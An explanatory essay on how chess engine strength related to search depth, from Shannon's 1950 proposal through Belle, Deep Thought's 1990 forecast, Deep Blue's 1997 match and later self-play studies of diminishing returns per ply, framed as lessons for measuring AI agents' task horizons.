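# What the history of game engine strength shows about measuring growth in planning horizon

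## Ratings, search depth and horizons: what each one measures

A game engine is a computer program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. Chess engines have the longest history. Claude Shannon described how to build one in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), and today's engines beat every human player. For most of that time, programmers have described an engine by its search depth, which is how far ahead it looks before choosing a move, and its rating, which measures how well it plays based on the results of its games. Search depth is a simple kind of planning horizon, and ratings measure strength independently of it, so there are about seventy years of evidence from chess on how closely a longer horizon goes with greater strength.

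Since 2025, researchers have also rated AI agents, programs that carry out many-step jobs on a computer, by the length of the tasks they complete. They measure length by the time a human expert needs, not by how long the agent runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, defines an agent's task horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%.

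### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, designed his system for human tournaments. The federation began using it in 1960, and the World Chess Federation followed in 1970. The system turns a difference between two ratings into a prediction. If D is player A's rating minus player B's, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

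where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

With a rating gap of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or just under 76%, which is about 76 points over 100 games.

The formula can also be inverted to give the rating gap from a result: D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)), where s is the share of points scored. Suppose a new version of an engine scores 58% against the old one. Then s / (1 − s) is 0.58/0.42, or 1.381, its logarithm is 0.140, and the gap is 56 points. The table for this curve in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) lists a 58% score for any gap from 53 to 59 points.

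An engine can score 58% over 100 games by winning 58 and losing 42, or by winning 16, drawing 84 and losing none. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* reports that strong engines with equal ratings drew between 46% and 84% of their games, depending on their level, compared with 35% to 55% for human tournament players. If all 100 games are decisive, one standard error on a 58% score is about five percentage points, and scores within that range correspond to rating gaps of about 22 to 92 points. Small improvements to an engine therefore take thousands of games to confirm.

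The logistic shape follows from Elo's assumption that odds multiply. If A outscores B by 3.16 to 1, and B outscores C by 3.16 to 1, then A should outscore C by 10 to 1. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition, so two gaps of 200 points make one of 400, for which the formula predicts a score of 91%. Berg tested the formula on about 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 engine games and found it largely accurate. It doesn't account for the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points to humans and 39 to engines. When the players are badly matched, the weaker human scores a little better than predicted, and the weaker engine a little worse.

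After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the federation chooses. The World Chess Federation sets K at 10 for top players, so a top player who draws against an opponent rated 200 points lower loses 2.6 points.

The rating scale has no true zero. Elo compared it with temperature in Celsius, where differences have meaning but ratios do not, and noted that chess lacks even an equivalent of the freezing and boiling points of water to fix the numbers. Adding 500 to every rating changes no prediction, so an engine rated 3,000 is not "half as strong again" as one rated 2,000, and a rating has meaning only among players connected by games. Regan points out in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that games between computers do not connect into the human rating system, so a 3,500 on an engine list and a 2,800 on the human list are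 on separate scales.

### How an engine looks ahead

An engine needs a way to tell good positions from bad ones. Shannon proposed an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking at later moves. His example counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts the opponent's total. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. He offered it only as an illustration. The score is clearly misleading halfway through an exchange of queens, when it puts one side nine points ahead although the other side is about to recapture.

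Looking ahead corrects much of this. Shannon explained the method, called minimax, with a small tree in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, making nine final positions. The program scores all nine from White's point of view. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth only the lowest of its three scores. Those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. The second move might have led to a much better position if Black replied badly, but minimax gives that no weight. In a longer search, the program works back from the final positions in the same way, taking the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is.

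Programmers call each position in such a tree a node, and each move by one side a ply. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) traces the word "ply" to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on machine learning. Shannon's small tree is two plies deep; a search of ten plies looks five moves ahead for each player. A program's search horizon is the depth at which it stops searching and uses its evaluation function.

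A search horizon can itself cause bad moves. Marsland (1986), in *Chess by Computer*, describes a 1979 game in which the machine Belle, playing White, had an easy win. Its search found a line in which Black would promote a pawn unless White gave up a bishop for it. The line was harmless because Black would not have had enough pieces left to win. Belle nevertheless offered a pawn to delay the promotion, which pushed it past the last ply of the search, where it no longer affected the score. Black answered with a knight move that attacked two pieces at once, and the game was soon a draw. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Searching a few plies deeper would only have moved the point at which such errors occur, whereas evaluating the threat as harmless would have prevented the mistake.

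### Why depth is expensive

The number of legal moves in a position is the tree's branching factor. Shannon estimated it at about 30 for chess, and Marsland at about 35. If there are W moves at every node, a search of D plies ends in W^D positions. With 35 moves at every node, a six-ply search ends in 1.8 billion positions. Shannon, using his lower figure, estimated a billion and calculated that a machine scoring one position every microsecond would need more than 16 minutes per move.

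Shannon's own tree shows why most of that work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has examined all three replies to White's first move and scored the move +1. The first reply it tries against the second move scores −7. The program can now drop the second move without examining the other two replies, because Black already has an answer that makes it worse than the first. The same happens with the third move if the reply scoring −6 comes up first. The program has then scored five positions instead of nine and reached the same decision.

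This is alpha-beta pruning, named after the two bounds that the program carries down the tree: the score that one side is already sure of, and the score to which the other side can already hold it. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. Had the refuting replies come last in the example, it would have had to score all nine positions. In the ideal case, with the best move first at every node, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that the number of final positions falls from W^D to

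W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round half of D up and down. For Shannon's tree this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess at six plies it gives about 86,000 in place of 1.8 billion. Roughly speaking, perfect ordering lets a program search twice as deep for the same effort.

An engine designer then cares about the effective branching factor, the number of times more nodes the engine needs to search one ply deeper. Regan puts it at about 6 for alpha-beta with good move ordering, which is close to the square root of 35. Pruning greatly reduces the work for each ply, but the work still multiplies, so four more plies take 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 times as much. A machine that runs the same program twice as fast gets only about 0.4 of a ply deeper, and one that runs it a thousand times as fast gains a little less than four plies. So steady growth in depth requires exponential growth in computation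 unless programmers lower the branching factor. They did this with selective search, which looks less deeply at moves that seem poor and, according to Regan, can bring the factor below 2.

### Inputs, intermediate quantities and outcomes

Speed and computation are inputs to a game engine, and its rating is an outcome based on the results of its games. Search depth lies between them. It depends on how much computation is available and how the program uses it, and its effect on those results depends on the quality of the evaluation function.

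Computation converts to depth at one rate and depth converts to rating points at another, and the two rates are easy to confuse. Suppose an engine gains 100 points from each extra ply. If its effective branching factor is 6, an extra ply takes about 2.6 doublings of computation, so each doubling adds about 39 points. If its branching factor is 2, an extra ply takes one doubling, so each doubling adds 100 points. Measuring points per ply would not reveal the difference between these engines, even though the second gains more than twice as many points per doubling.

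Inputs such as computing power can be very misleading measures of an engine's strength. Regan cites an experiment from 2014 in which a current engine on a smartphone trounced a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster, so ranking the two by computation would have picked the wrong winner. Ratings avoid this problem because they do not depend on how an engine produces its moves. In Regan's account of progress in games, results are the fixed measure, and designers can improve them however they like.

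People used search depth largely because games against suitable opponents were scarce. Regan counts only a few hundred notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions in forty years, and a dozen at most for any major version of a machine. A designer who wanted to know how a machine would fare against a grandmaster could not wait for a rating, but could measure depth immediately and work out in advance how much a faster machine would add.

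In the late 1970s, Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec gave 24 test positions to programs and to humans of known rating. The humans found between 2 and 21 of the right moves, and their scores clearly matched their ratings. The programs' scores broadly agreed with their existing ratings. But the samples were small, and today's engines solve the twelve tactical positions instantly, so those positions can no longer tell them apart. A set of problems calibrated on people is easier to run than a tournament, but it measures only the skills those problems require.

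### Five questions for a horizon metric

We can use the history of game engines to ask five questions about search depth, and the same questions apply to any other measure of how far ahead a system can plan or how long a task it can manage.

1. Does a higher value mean a stronger system? This is easiest to test on one program set to two different depths, where nothing else varies. It is a much harder requirement when the two depths belong to different programs, and that is the comparison people usually want to make.

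2. Does one unit buy the same strength throughout the range? The tenth ply may be worth less than the fifth. Equal steps on a horizon scale need not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI agents the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

3. Does the same value mean the same thing in two different systems? Engines report a nominal depth, and they do not all count alike. The engine Rybka treated its bottom four levels of search as a unit, so that Regan compares its reported depth of 10 with 13 or 14 in other engines. For human players a single figure hardly exists. Shannon quotes a study by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered 44 positions in all, along sixteen lines that ran from a single move to nine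 plies.

4. Did forecasts made from it hold? A forecast of this kind has two parts, the value that the metric will reach by some date and what that value will bring. Either can fail without the other. A machine may reach the predicted depth on schedule and still play worse than its designers expected. In 1990 two teams of chess-machine builders looked at the prospects of deeper search and came to opposite conclusions about the strength it would bring.

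5. Did the relation survive a change of method? If every engine in a sample searches in much the same way, depth and strength may rise together because all of them turn computation into good moves by the same route. An engine built on another principle could be stronger at a smaller depth, and the old conversion from plies to points would say nothing useful about it. Chess is a good place to look for such breaks, since its programmers changed their methods more than once while the rules of the game stayed the same.

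## 1950 to 1997: search depth as the measure of chess machines, and the forecast made from it

Shannon described two ways for a machine to choose which lines to search, and they imply different views of how much depth matters. A full-width search, which he called type A, examines every legal move down to a fixed depth. A selective search, which he called type B, examines only the moves that look promising and follows each line until the position is stable.

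Shannon expected a type A program to play slowly and weakly. It would search only three moves ahead for each side and stop there in every line, even with a king in check. Good human players, by contrast, examine a few lines and follow each to a sensible stopping point. A world champion's longest combinations ran to 15 or 20 moves, and amateurs seldom looked further than six or eight.

Type B needs two extra rules. The first determines when to stop searching a line. In Shannon's crude version, the search continues while a piece attacks a more valuable one, while any piece has more attackers than defenders, or while there is a check, up to a limit of about ten moves. The second rule determines which moves to search. Checks, captures and attacks score high and defensive moves score medium, and the score needed to be searched rises as the line gets longer, so the search narrows.

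Shannon believed that a machine with both rules would play a fairly strong game at about human speed. The second rule is the risky one, because a program that discards a good move at the first ply cannot recover it by searching deeper. He warned about moves that leave a piece open to capture, which look like blunders but are often very strong because the opponent cannot safely take the piece.

### The horizon effect

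By the early 1970s the best programs searched about five plies and were hardly stronger than the best program of 1968. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, thought their design was at fault. He named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) works through several positions in which it occurs.

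The programs he examined already had a partial defence, a quiescence search run at the end of the main search. It follows captures until none is worth making, so that the evaluation function does not have to score a position halfway through an exchange. The problem arises at the boundary between the two searches, because the quiescence search leaves out threats that are not captures, which the main search includes.

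Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retells Berliner's main example in modern notation. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The natural retreat is to b3, but then another black pawn advances to c4 and traps the bishop. A program searching three plies tries the retreat, the pawn advance and any third move, and its quiescence search correctly finds that White loses the bishop.

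The program then tries pushing a white pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and the material stays level. If Black takes the pawn, White retreats the bishop to b3, which ends the three-ply search. Black's next move would be the pawn advance to c4, but the quiescence search leaves it out because it is not a capture. The program therefore scores the line as one pawn down with the bishop safe, which is better than losing the bishop, so it gives up the pawn.

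One move later, White's bishop is still threatened and the search finds another way to delay its loss. White's rook captures a bishop on d7, Black recaptures, and White's bishop moves to b3. White has now lost a pawn and exchanged a rook for a bishop, and Black still wins the bishop on b3. Berliner had watched programs delay a loss like this for five or six consecutive moves, until a winning position became hopeless.

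Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the strongest program of the 1960s, addressed the problem by having his program extend each new best line by two plies to check that the advantage was still there. This check reveals the pawn sacrifice above, but it does not catch a threat that takes two moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon could not solve the problem and noted that such positions are fairly easy to construct at any depth.

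He also described a second form, in which a program takes a small gain now because a larger one lies beyond its search depth. In one of his endgames, White can reposition a bishop and then promote a pawn by force. A three-ply search instead pushes the pawn at once, and Black gives up a knight for it. White is still ahead, but has to win with a bishop and knight instead of a queen, which is difficult.

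Berliner thought master chess required much more depth than full-width programs could reach. In his own games he had to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once, and he argued that a program unable to search ten plies would be vulnerable to every ten-ply threat. His program CAPS-II therefore searched selectively, with an effective branching factor of 1.5 to 3, and regularly reached ten plies. It solved tactical problems that other programs could not, but it did not play complete games well.

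### Full-width programs reach master strength

Full-width programs kept improving despite the horizon effect. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, report that in 1976 Chess 4.5, a program from Northwestern University, ran on a supercomputer ten times as fast as its usual machine and played more than one rating class (200 points) better. If each extra ply takes six times the work, a tenfold speedup adds about 1.3 plies, so the unchanged program gained more than 150 points per ply.

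Joe Condon and Ken Thompson built Belle at Bell Laboratories from circuits designed for chess. In the early 1980s it became the first machine to play at the level of a US national master, a rating of 2,200. It searched about eight plies, two fewer than Berliner had thought necessary. The horizon effect remained, but deeper search had pushed many of the errors too far ahead for human masters to exploit regularly.

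Belle also won a direct contest between the two strategies. It tied for first place at the 1980 computer world championship with Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. The playoff is slim evidence for that, because the two programs differed in nearly everything, but other programmers were reaching the same view. Blitz began as a selective searcher, but its developers found that the time saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk. They switched to searching every move when they got access to a Cray supercomputer.

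Even then, depth was a poor guide to the relative strength of programs with different designs. Hsu (1999) cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, whereas four more plies multiply it by up to a thousand. Ranking the two programs by the depth of their main search would have been wrong by four plies, or about 800 rating points at the rates that programmers then used.

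### Thompson's experiments with Belle

Thompson measured the value of depth directly in the late 1970s by having Belle play against itself. Both sides used the same evaluation function, but one searched one ply deeper. He tested depths from three to eight plies, with 20 games for each neighbouring pair, or 100 in all.

The three-ply version scored 4 out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gap of 241 Elo points by Elo's formula. The four-ply version then scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-ply version, a gap of 168 points. The average over the whole range was 246 points per ply, so the last three steps averaged about 274. The experiment therefore showed no sign that extra plies were losing their value.

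Twenty games is a small sample, however. If none is drawn, scores within one standard error of 80% correspond to rating differences of about 155 to 360 points, so the difference between 241 and 168 could easily be chance. Later self-play experiments, such as Heinz's with the program Fritz 6, used a thousand games or more for each match.

In a second, larger experiment, Thompson matched every depth from four to nine plies against every other, for a total of 300 games across 15 pairings. The average gain fell to 217 points per ply. The gains shrank as depth increased, and the curve dropped below a straight line at ratings above about 2,000. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane put the start of the serious flattening at eight plies. Condon and Thompson published the results, noting that ratings at the greater depths grew more slowly than predicted, but left any major conclusion to the reader.

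The prediction came from Monroe Newborn, who organised the first computer chess championships. He had compared the ratings of existing programs with their speeds and suggested that each doubling of speed adds 100 points. With an effective branching factor of 5.5, one ply takes about 2.5 doublings, so his rule means about 250 points per ply. The average in Thompson's first experiment agrees with this almost exactly. In the second, the rule held only from four to six plies, the range Newborn had observed in existing programs.

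Thompson recalled in a 2005 interview that he had also made a rough estimate in the early 1980s of the depth needed for world-class play. He put it at 12 or 13 plies, at which a machine might compete for the world title without necessarily winning it. The estimate deserves less than full credit as a forecast because he was recalling it eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. It does suggest that Thompson, who took the flattening seriously, still expected depth to be enough.

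Belle's experiments varied only search depth, and strength clearly rose with it. They are good evidence that a longer horizon makes a machine stronger when nothing else changes, which is the easiest thing to establish about a horizon metric. They are much weaker evidence about the next ten years of chess machines, because nobody intended to run Belle's evaluation function at 14 plies.

### The forecast of 1990

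At a 1984 conference, a panel of chess programmers discussed when a computer would be the best player in the world. According to Marsland, Newborn said it would happen in five years, Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt said about the end of the century, and Thompson said it was inevitable eventually. Marsland said never, or not until people knew the limits of human skill. These experts disagreed despite having the same evidence. A rule for converting computing speed into rating points offered a way to replace such guesses with a calculation.

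The best known of these calculations came from Feng-hsiung Hsu, Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk, who designed Deep Thought as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988 it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a major tournament. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 50% in ten games against grandmasters and held a US rating of 2,552. Since reaching a search speed of 750,000 positions a second, it had performed at a level above 2,600.

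*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), published in *Scientific American*, forecast the speed and search depth of Deep Thought's successor. Hsu was designing a chip that would search at least three million positions a second, and the new machine would run 1,000 of these chips in parallel. Allowing for the losses from parallel search, the team expected more than a billion positions a second, over 1,000 times the speed of Deep Thought. They expected the machine to search 14 or 15 plies in most lines and 30 to 60 in forcing lines, where one side has few replies.

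They then estimated how much the extra speed would raise the machine's rating. Each additional ply required searching about six times as many positions and, since the 1970s, each had added about 200 rating points. A thousandfold increase in speed would add log(1,000)/log(6), or 3.9 plies, which amounts to about 770 points. Rounding this to 800 and adding it to Deep Thought's 2,600 gave the new machine a predicted rating of 3,400, which they put at 500 points above the highest rating that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, had reached. The depth forecast is consistent with the same sixfold growth. At a billion positions a second, the machine could search 180 billion positions in a three-minute move, enough for about 14½ plies.

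The article predicted the rating only if the observed relation between speed and strength continued to hold. It also predicted, more cautiously, that speed alone would let the machine "mount a serious challenge to the world champion", and that with other planned improvements it would win, perhaps as soon as 1992.

Even if the relation held, the extrapolation was so long that the forecast depended heavily on the relation's exact form. The 1995 overview by Hsu, Campbell and Hoane gives the return as about 200 points per ply or close to 100 points per doubling of speed, and treats the two as equivalent. If each ply takes six times the work, however, 200 points per ply is only 77 per doubling. The difference is too small to measure in a normal tournament when a machine is twice as fast, but it grows to about 230 points when the machine is a thousand times as fast, and the forecast could as easily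 have been 3,600.

The forecast also went well beyond Thompson's data. The deepest version of Belle searched nine plies, and the gains were already shrinking there. Hsu and colleagues wrote in 1995 that the flattening "did not actually happen when faster chess automata finally appeared". Deep Thought and its rival Hitech both played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speeds. Hsu and his colleagues were not sure why. The possible reasons they gave were that Belle's designers might not have tuned it for greater speed, that the newer machines searched more selectively, and that deep search might need different chess knowledge in the evaluation function.

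Any of these explanations would weaken the case for extrapolating. Thompson had varied only search depth. The comparison with Deep Thought changed the search, the evaluation function and the depth together, so the newer machines could have stayed on a straight line because better design made up for smaller gains from each added ply. Projecting that line forward assumes that design will keep improving at a similar rate, which is reasonable to expect but does not follow from greater search depth.

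### Nolot's objection

When the French magazine *Pour la Science* published a translation of the Scientific American article, it printed comments by the chess writer Pierre Nolot. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated them into English for an internet newsgroup. Nolot objected that the article contradicted itself. If the machine would play at 3,400 and Kasparov was rated 2,800, it should win a 25-game match by about 24 to 1. He asked why the article said only that the machine would threaten the champion, when by the article's own figures it would destroy him.

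His arithmetic is right. With a gap of 600 points, the stronger player's expected score is 97%, or about 24 points out of 25. With the article's figure of 500 points, it is 95%, which still leaves Kasparov with little more than one point. Nolot also doubted the premise. He thought that strategy mattered more than tactics at the highest level, and that Deep Thought had no strategy and would probably still have none in 1992.

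Hsu replied in the newsgroup two days after Alliot's post. He wrote that the 3,400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the English version made the reservations about it fairly obvious. His reply resolves the contradiction but leaves little reason to rely on the number. The people who knew the machine best did not expect each extra ply to add the full 200 points against Kasparov, and they had no other formula.

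Hsu and colleagues reported Kasparov's own objection in the article. He accepted that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the best players to prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses. His objection also applies to ratings, because Elo's formula does not include how much one player has studied another.

### Deep Blue in 1997

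IBM built the successor, Deep Blue, which played two matches against Kasparov. In 1996 they were level after four games, but Kasparov won the last two and took the match 4–2. Hsu's team then revised the chess chip, and in May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion in a match.

| | Forecast in 1990 | Deep Blue in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Match win over Kasparov | perhaps 1992 | May 1997 |
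| Positions per second | over 1 billion | about 200 million |
| Depth in most lines | 14 or 15 plies | about 12 plies |
| Depth in forcing lines | 30 to 60 plies | about 40 plies |
| Rating compared with Kasparov's | 500 points higher | 58 points higher, from the match score |

The machine reached only a fifth of its planned speed. Hsu reports that it had 480 chips instead of the planned 1,000, and that each searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second instead of three million. Together the chips could have searched at most about a billion positions a second, but they were hard to coordinate, and the sustained speed was a fifth of that. Much of the delay came from designing the new chip, which took more than three years, compared with six months for Deep Thought's.

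The machine's depth fell short of the forecast by more than its lower speed explains. Searching five times slower reduces depth by 0.9 of a ply, which would have left the machine at 13 or 14 plies. Deep Blue searched nearly 40 billion positions per move, enough for about 13½ plies if each ply takes six times the work of the one before, but its regular search reached about 12. The rest of the work presumably went into the forcing lines, which the machine followed to about 40 plies. By 1997, the depth of the regular search therefore reflected only part of the machine's work.

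### Redoing the forecast

To judge the forecast of strength, we should first replace the forecast speed with the actual one. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue was about 267 times as fast as Deep Thought. That speedup allows log(267)/log(6), or 3.1, more plies of search, which add about 620 points at 200 points per ply. The corrected forecast is 3,220 if we start from Deep Thought's performance level of 2,600, and just under 3,180 if we start from its official rating of 2,552.

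Those numbers are on the American scale of 1990. The article's figures put Kasparov at 2,900 on that scale, while Nolot used Kasparov's international rating of 2,800. The gap between the two players is therefore safer to compare than their ratings. The corrected forecast puts Deep Blue 280 to 320 points above Kasparov, which corresponds to a score of 5 or slightly more out of 6.

Deep Blue scored 3½. As a share of the points that is 58.3%, and

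D = 400 × log₁₀(0.583 / 0.417) = 58 points.

The original forecast of a 500-point gap was off by about 440 points. The shortfall in speed explains 180 of those points. The other 260 come from an error in converting search depth to playing strength, unless they were due to luck.

Luck could explain a good deal, because six games give only a very rough estimate of a rating. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. Given those results, one standard error on the score is about 14 percentage points, which puts Deep Blue between 40 rating points weaker than Kasparov and nearly 170 stronger. A 95% range runs from about 140 rating points weaker to 310 stronger. The corrected forecast lies at the very top of that range.

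If Deep Blue had been 320 rating points stronger than Kasparov, as the corrected forecast implies, and about a fifth of their games were drawn, it would have scored 3½ or less in about one match in forty. With a 280-point advantage, it would have done so in about one match in eighteen. The match is therefore fairly good evidence, but not proof, that the old return per ply did not hold against Kasparov. His 4–2 win in 1996 also supports this conclusion, since it converts to a gap of 120 points in his favour, though he was playing an earlier version of the machine.

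The match also gives an estimate of the return itself. In 1990 Deep Thought was about 300 points below Kasparov, and in 1997 Deep Blue was 58 above him, a gain of 358 points for 3.1 plies, or about 115 points per ply. The same calculation with the 95% range gives from about 50 to just under 200 points per ply.

Deep Thought 2, an intermediate machine, provides a rough check. The team completed it in 1991 and improved it until 1995, and it searched three to five million positions a second. Hsu and his co-authors judged it about 200 points weaker than Kasparov, compared with about 350 for Deep Thought. It had therefore gained about 150 points for roughly one extra ply, and part of that gain came from better chess knowledge and new software.

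### The forecast of 1995

Hsu, Campbell and Hoane made a second forecast before either match, and it was much more accurate. They still assumed a gain of 200 points per ply but changed their estimate of the opponent's strength. Deep Thought was rated 350 points below Kasparov when they met in 1989, and Kasparov had studied all of the machine's games beforehand. They estimated that this preparation could have been worth another 200 points. To close a gap of 550 points, the machine had to search about three plies deeper, which required 216 times the speed. They therefore expected it to need at least 150 million positions a second to equal Kasparov.

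Deep Blue ran slightly faster than that, at 200 million positions a second. Their method gives it an advantage of about 80 rating points at that speed, and the match score gives 58. The agreement is much closer than six games could guarantee, so some of it must be luck.

The match result fits a return of 200 points per ply with a 200-point allowance for Kasparov's preparation, but it also fits a return of 130 points per ply with no allowance. The forecast's success therefore does not show that a ply was still worth 200 points. Distinguishing between these estimates would have required a rating for Deep Blue from many games against many opponents, which it never acquired.

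Independent evidence supported some allowance. In 1984 the supercomputer program Cray Blitz played four games against David Levy, an international master of comparable strength, and lost all four because Levy knew how to exploit the usual weaknesses of computers. According to Hsu, Kasparov won the last two games of the 1996 match in the same way. A rating averages results against opponents who mostly do not prepare for one particular machine, whereas a world champion facing a machine in a match does.

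### A different evaluation function

Deep Blue differed from Deep Thought in its evaluation function as well as its speed, but both forecasts accounted only for the speed. Deep Thought's evaluation function had about 120 adjustable parameters, and its designers admitted that the function was probably worse than those of the top commercial programs. Deep Blue's evaluation function took up two thirds of the new chip's area. It scored features such as king safety, trapped pieces and control of open lines. The team could adjust the weight of each feature in software, and did so between games of the 1997 match.

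The 1990 forecast of 3,400 counted speed alone, and the machine's designers expected their other improvements to add to it, which makes the shortfall harder to excuse. If better evaluation contributed some of the 358 points that the machine gained on Kasparov, then the extra plies contributed less than 115 points each. It is impossible to say how much less, because nobody tested the old evaluation function at the new depth.

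The designers had moved away from depth as the main goal. In his 1998 slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu plotted rating against search depth for Belle, Hitech and Deep Thought, with a target zone for Deep Blue further along. He wrote that speed appeared to be necessary but might not be enough. Deep Thought had played at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in matches, where strong players learn from a machine's mistakes and target the same weakness again.

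For the rematch, the team therefore put chess knowledge ahead of speed. Hsu estimated that the software work they skipped to make time for it could have made Deep Blue two to four times as fast. By the 1990 rule, that would have added 80 to 150 rating points.

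## 1997 to 2013: what one more ply was worth

Deep Blue's match gave only a rough value for an extra ply. Self-play matches like those Thompson ran with Belle, in which only the search depth differs, can give a more precise one. Researchers and hobbyists repeated the experiment with many engines, and until about 2000 they disagreed on whether the ninth ply was worth less than the fifth.

Depth in these experiments is nominal depth. The engine searches to one ply, then two, then three, and stops after the round the experimenter has chosen. Heinz (2000) points out in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that within each round the program usually follows some lines beyond the limit and cuts others short, as it normally does.

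### Matches of 16 to 80 games

In 1990 Berliner's team tested its machine Hitech together with Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge. Between four and nine plies, an extra ply added an average of 195 rating points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech. Jonathan Schaeffer's program Phoenix gained 228 points per ply in 1996. A year later The Turk, by Yngvi Björnsson and Andreas Junghanns, gained about 200. From six plies onwards, the deeper copy of The Turk scored slightly better with each added ply.

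Most programmers expected the gains to shrink, since a program that already plays perfectly gains nothing by looking further. The gains do shrink in Othello and checkers. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) argued that chess matches did not show this because programs searching up to nine plies make so many errors that the deeper-searching copy can keep winning roughly 80% of the points. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) also attributed the apparently constant gain per ply to properties of chess and chess programs.

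Heinz thought the matches were too short. The longest, with The Turk, had 80 games each. If the deeper copy scores 75% over 80 games, the 95% range runs from about 65% to 85%, or from 110 to 295 rating points, so a match of that length could easily miss a decline of a third. *Self-Play Experiments Revisited* (Heinz, 2000) reanalysed the published matches in all three games and found that none demonstrated diminishing returns with confidence. The contrast between chess and the other two games, which Junghanns and Schaeffer had set out to explain, was therefore not established either. Heinz estimated that it takes 400 games per version to demonstrate a decline and at least 1,000 to measure it.

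In a 2003 forum post, Martin Fierz made the same complaint about the 40-game matches of the checkers program Chinook. But he had repeated the experiment himself and thought its conclusion was right.

### Three thousand games per match

Heinz's own experiment used Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. Copies of the program played each opening twice, with colours reversed, and he switched off learning so that the copies stayed identical. His first report had between 1,050 and 3,000 games per match. He later extended every match to 3,000 games, and Haworth's *Self-Play* (2003) gives the final results.

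| Depths | Wins for deeper copy | Draws | Losses | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 68.4% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 65.9% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 62.9% | 92 |
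| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 61.8% | 84 |

The twelfth ply was worth half as much as the seventh. Haworth also found stronger evidence for the decline than Heinz had claimed. Heinz had treated two draws as a win plus a loss, which overstates the uncertainty because a draw moves the score less than a decisive game. With draws counted properly, the declines from the sixth ply to the eighth, tenth and twelfth, and from the seventh to the ninth and eleventh, are almost certain. Even 6,000 games are too few to tell whether some neighbouring plies, such as the eighth and ninth, differ in value.

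Draws account for much of the decline. The deeper copy won 4.2 games for every one it lost at both six and ten plies, but its gain fell from 159 points to 115 because the share of draws rose from 31% to 48%. The ratio of wins to losses dropped only at eleven and twelve plies, to 3.2 and then 3.0.

The hobbyist Ajedrecista found the same thing in a different engine, Quazar 0.4, in matches of 2,500 games (*Diminishing returns in fixed depth testing revisited*). The gain from one more ply fell from 214 Elo points at the sixth ply to 147 at the tenth. Wins per loss fell only from 7.2 to 6.2, while draws rose from 27% to 45%.

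The stronger side loses half a point with each draw, so the decline in rating gain is real. But part of the cause lies in chess itself, where a small advantage is often not enough to win. This gives some support to Junghanns and his colleagues. When both copies blunder often, the deeper one has many mistakes to punish, but as errors become rarer, more games stay level. Heinz was not convinced by their argument, but the draws in his own matches are what we would expect if it were right.

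### Houdini from 6 to 20 plies

In a 2013 article, Diogo Ferreira of the Technical University of Lisbon studied searches eight plies deeper than Heinz had. He asked how deep a grandmaster thinks, and tried to match a player's Elo rating to a search depth. He knew that calculation is only part of how people play, so the matching depth indicates a player's strength, not how many moves the player actually looks ahead.

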